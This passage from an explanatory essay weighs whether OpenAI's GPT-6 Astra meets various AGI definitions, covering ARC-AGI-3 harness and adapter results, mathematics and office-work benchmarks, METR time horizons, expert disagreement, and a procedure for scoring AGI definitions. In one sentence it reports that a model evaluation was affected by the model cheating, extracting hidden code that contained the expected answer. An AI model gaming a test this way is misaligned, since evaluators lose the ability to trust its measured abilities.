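The dispute about Uplift's boundary also applies here, with software in place of people. But the adapter gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, whereas Uplift's mediators added ideas that the software hadn't had. The adapter is also much closer to Otto's notebook, since Astra has it at every step and doesn't need to weigh another person's opinion. This makes a fairly strong case for counting the adapter as part of the system. Bauschard makes a similar point about people, who rely on notebooks, calculators and institutions without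 anyone thinking them less intelligent for it.

The standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which is a good reason to keep it. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. For a comparison with people, though, the adapter seems fairer, because the roughly 500 members of the public who provided the human results didn't lose their train of thought between moves.

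With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. In a third set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs to fight guards and predict patrols. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such tools.

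The count of actions leaves out what Astra learned in training, so it covers only part of Chollet's measure, which also adjusts for prior knowledge. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Forrester points out that what Astra learns "dies with the run". A person who has worked out one game can still draw on that knowledge months later.

### Mathematics, office work and long tasks

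Astra's most impressive score outside ARC-AGI-3 is 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240.

Its results on ordinary work are less even. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer, for example by clicking through programs and filling in forms. Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, the test that resembles office work, Astra scored 41.4%, which is less than half the marks but more than double its predecessor's 18.1% and higher than every other model OpenAI listed.

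The most useful result for judging GPT-6 Astra by OpenAI's charter would be a score on GDPval, the company's own test of paid work across many occupations, but OpenAI didn't report one (EconoTimes, 2026).

Astra ranked differently on two indexes that each combine many tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points, level with its predecessor and 5 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra came first on an index from the research group Epoch AI, scoring 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 162. Neither result seems to mark the point at which narrow AI became general, and if broad ability makes Astra an AGI, Fable 5.1 probably qualifies too.

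How long Astra can work alone is harder to establish. Huxiu gives 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, but these figures are probably for another model. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gave the same 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in April. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the usual source for such figures, lists no update after May and no figure for Astra.

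METR, which evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. The figures don't measure how long the model spends working alone, and it may finish much faster than a person would.

Still, the two numbers show how much reliability matters. METR fits a curve to a model's results, which can take this form:

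chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, k is about 0.59. The same curve then gives a 95% horizon of only about five minutes, which would matter far more than the 12 hours to an employer who needs work to be right 19 times out of 20. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR avoids publishing horizons at very high reliability levels because small choices of method affect them too much.

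Even a new measurement might not settle the matter. METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

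### Which definitions Astra meets

Astra meets the more permissive definitions. Chen and colleagues argued that earlier models already qualified, and Astra is stronger on most of the evidence they used. Forrester also counts Astra as AGI. It followed good practice by publishing its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before its verdict. It looked for self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and found the first two barely sufficient. However, Forrester defines AGI as software that acts "across domains", while software at its first stage, "competent AGI", needs to work only within one domain and under close supervision. This means a system could apparently reach that stage without meeting the definition.

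Astra fails the AI Impacts definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It almost certainly falls short of 100% on the ten abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues too, because their memory tests check recall in a new session and Astra doesn't carry what it learns from one run to the next. OpenAI's coding tool now lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, which helps with long projects but isn't the lasting memory those tests measure.

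Several definitions remain undecided:

- **OpenAI's charter.** Astra is fairly autonomous. If a user doesn't answer its question, it can carry on with sensible assumptions and wait only on decisions with serious consequences. Nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most valuable work.
- **"Competent AGI" in "Levels of AGI".** Astra would have to match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and no published set of results covers enough of them.
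- **ARC Prize's definition.** An AGI could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has shown this for one kind of game.
- **Bennett's artificial scientist.** The prime number results are real research, but they answer questions that people had already asked. Bauschard reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, sees invention as the main remaining gap.

### What the experts disagree about

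Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks the argument is years out of date. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Language models train on a single task, predicting the next word, but he argues that doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that can do so can attempt almost anything. Some people who lose their speech after brain damage can still play chess, which shows that human reasoning can survive without language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly.

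He has a good case on breadth, but most of his opponents are asking for something other than breadth. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less. Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it only does what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that does what Goertzel can do, but faster, would still more than meet many definitions based on work.

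In ACS, Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such a failure would matter only under a definition that requires all human abilities. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes a stronger objection. She argues that high scores show only how a system performs on particular tests, and that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support a broader conclusion.

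Supporters of calling Astra AGI can point to projects it has completed. Huxiu reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had it build a virtual Library of Alexandria that visitors can walk through, with readable scrolls and rival accounts of the library's decline. The project combined programming, historical research and design, and Mollick says Astra can keep working on one project for days. He had early access to the model, as did most people who supplied such examples, so independent tests deserve more weight.

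Marcus, usually a critic, accepted that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance. In a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said he felt vindicated because Astra had built symbolic models of the world, which he had long argued AI needs.

### A procedure for judging claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes judging the definition behind a claim before judging the system. The user of this procedure gives the definition a low, partial or high mark on each of five criteria. These are the paper's own marks for four definitions:

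| What earns a high mark | OpenAI's charter | "Levels of AGI" | Ten mental abilities | Chollet's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test that other people can repeat | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Breadth that a claimant can't adjust afterwards | Partial | High | High | High |
| A clear rule on autonomy | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| An exact standard of comparison | Partial | Partial | High | High |
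| Results that stay comparable over time | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

A definition with a low mark is bad at settling disputes, but it may still be right about intelligence. The user then records who wrote the definition, who gains from the result, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. This second step produces a description instead of a mark, because a result can be true even if someone gains from it.

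Brockman's and Huang's September claims fail because neither defined AGI, so no result could have proved them wrong. Someone could test Brockman's claim against OpenAI's charter, but would first have to specify which occupations to include, how good the work must be and how much supervision is allowed. Until then, it is unclear which scores count. OpenAI also wrote the charter and benefits from the publicity, and the charter doesn't make anyone responsible for certifying the result.

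ARC Prize's test does better, because it is concrete and a separate organisation runs it. However, Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch, and changing metrics after the results are known makes scores harder to compare. ARC Prize has at least committed to publishing the results from both harnesses with clear labels.

Uplift's builders would get low marks on almost everything. They set no test that their "type" of AGI had to pass, and they compared the early system with a team of mostly teenage boys. They described the system as dependent on people in 2019 and as independent in 2023. They also wrote the definition, ran the test and announced the result themselves. They might earn a partial mark on autonomy, because they at least disclosed, by using the word "mediated", that people take part.

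The procedure has had little testing. One researcher chose and marked the definitions, and nobody has yet checked whether independent users would give the same marks.

It also has no criterion for outside help, which matters for both Astra and Uplift. The rule on autonomy comes closest, but it concerns whether a system sets its own goals, and a system could do that while people supplied its answers. A definition could therefore get five high marks without specifying which harness to use or whether mediators may take part. The paper invites readers to propose further criteria, and an obvious one would require a list, fixed before the test, of which software, tools and people may contribute and when. OpenAI would then have had to choose between the setups that scored 62.7% and 99.9% before seeing either score, and Uplift's builders would have had to state how many people were helping it.
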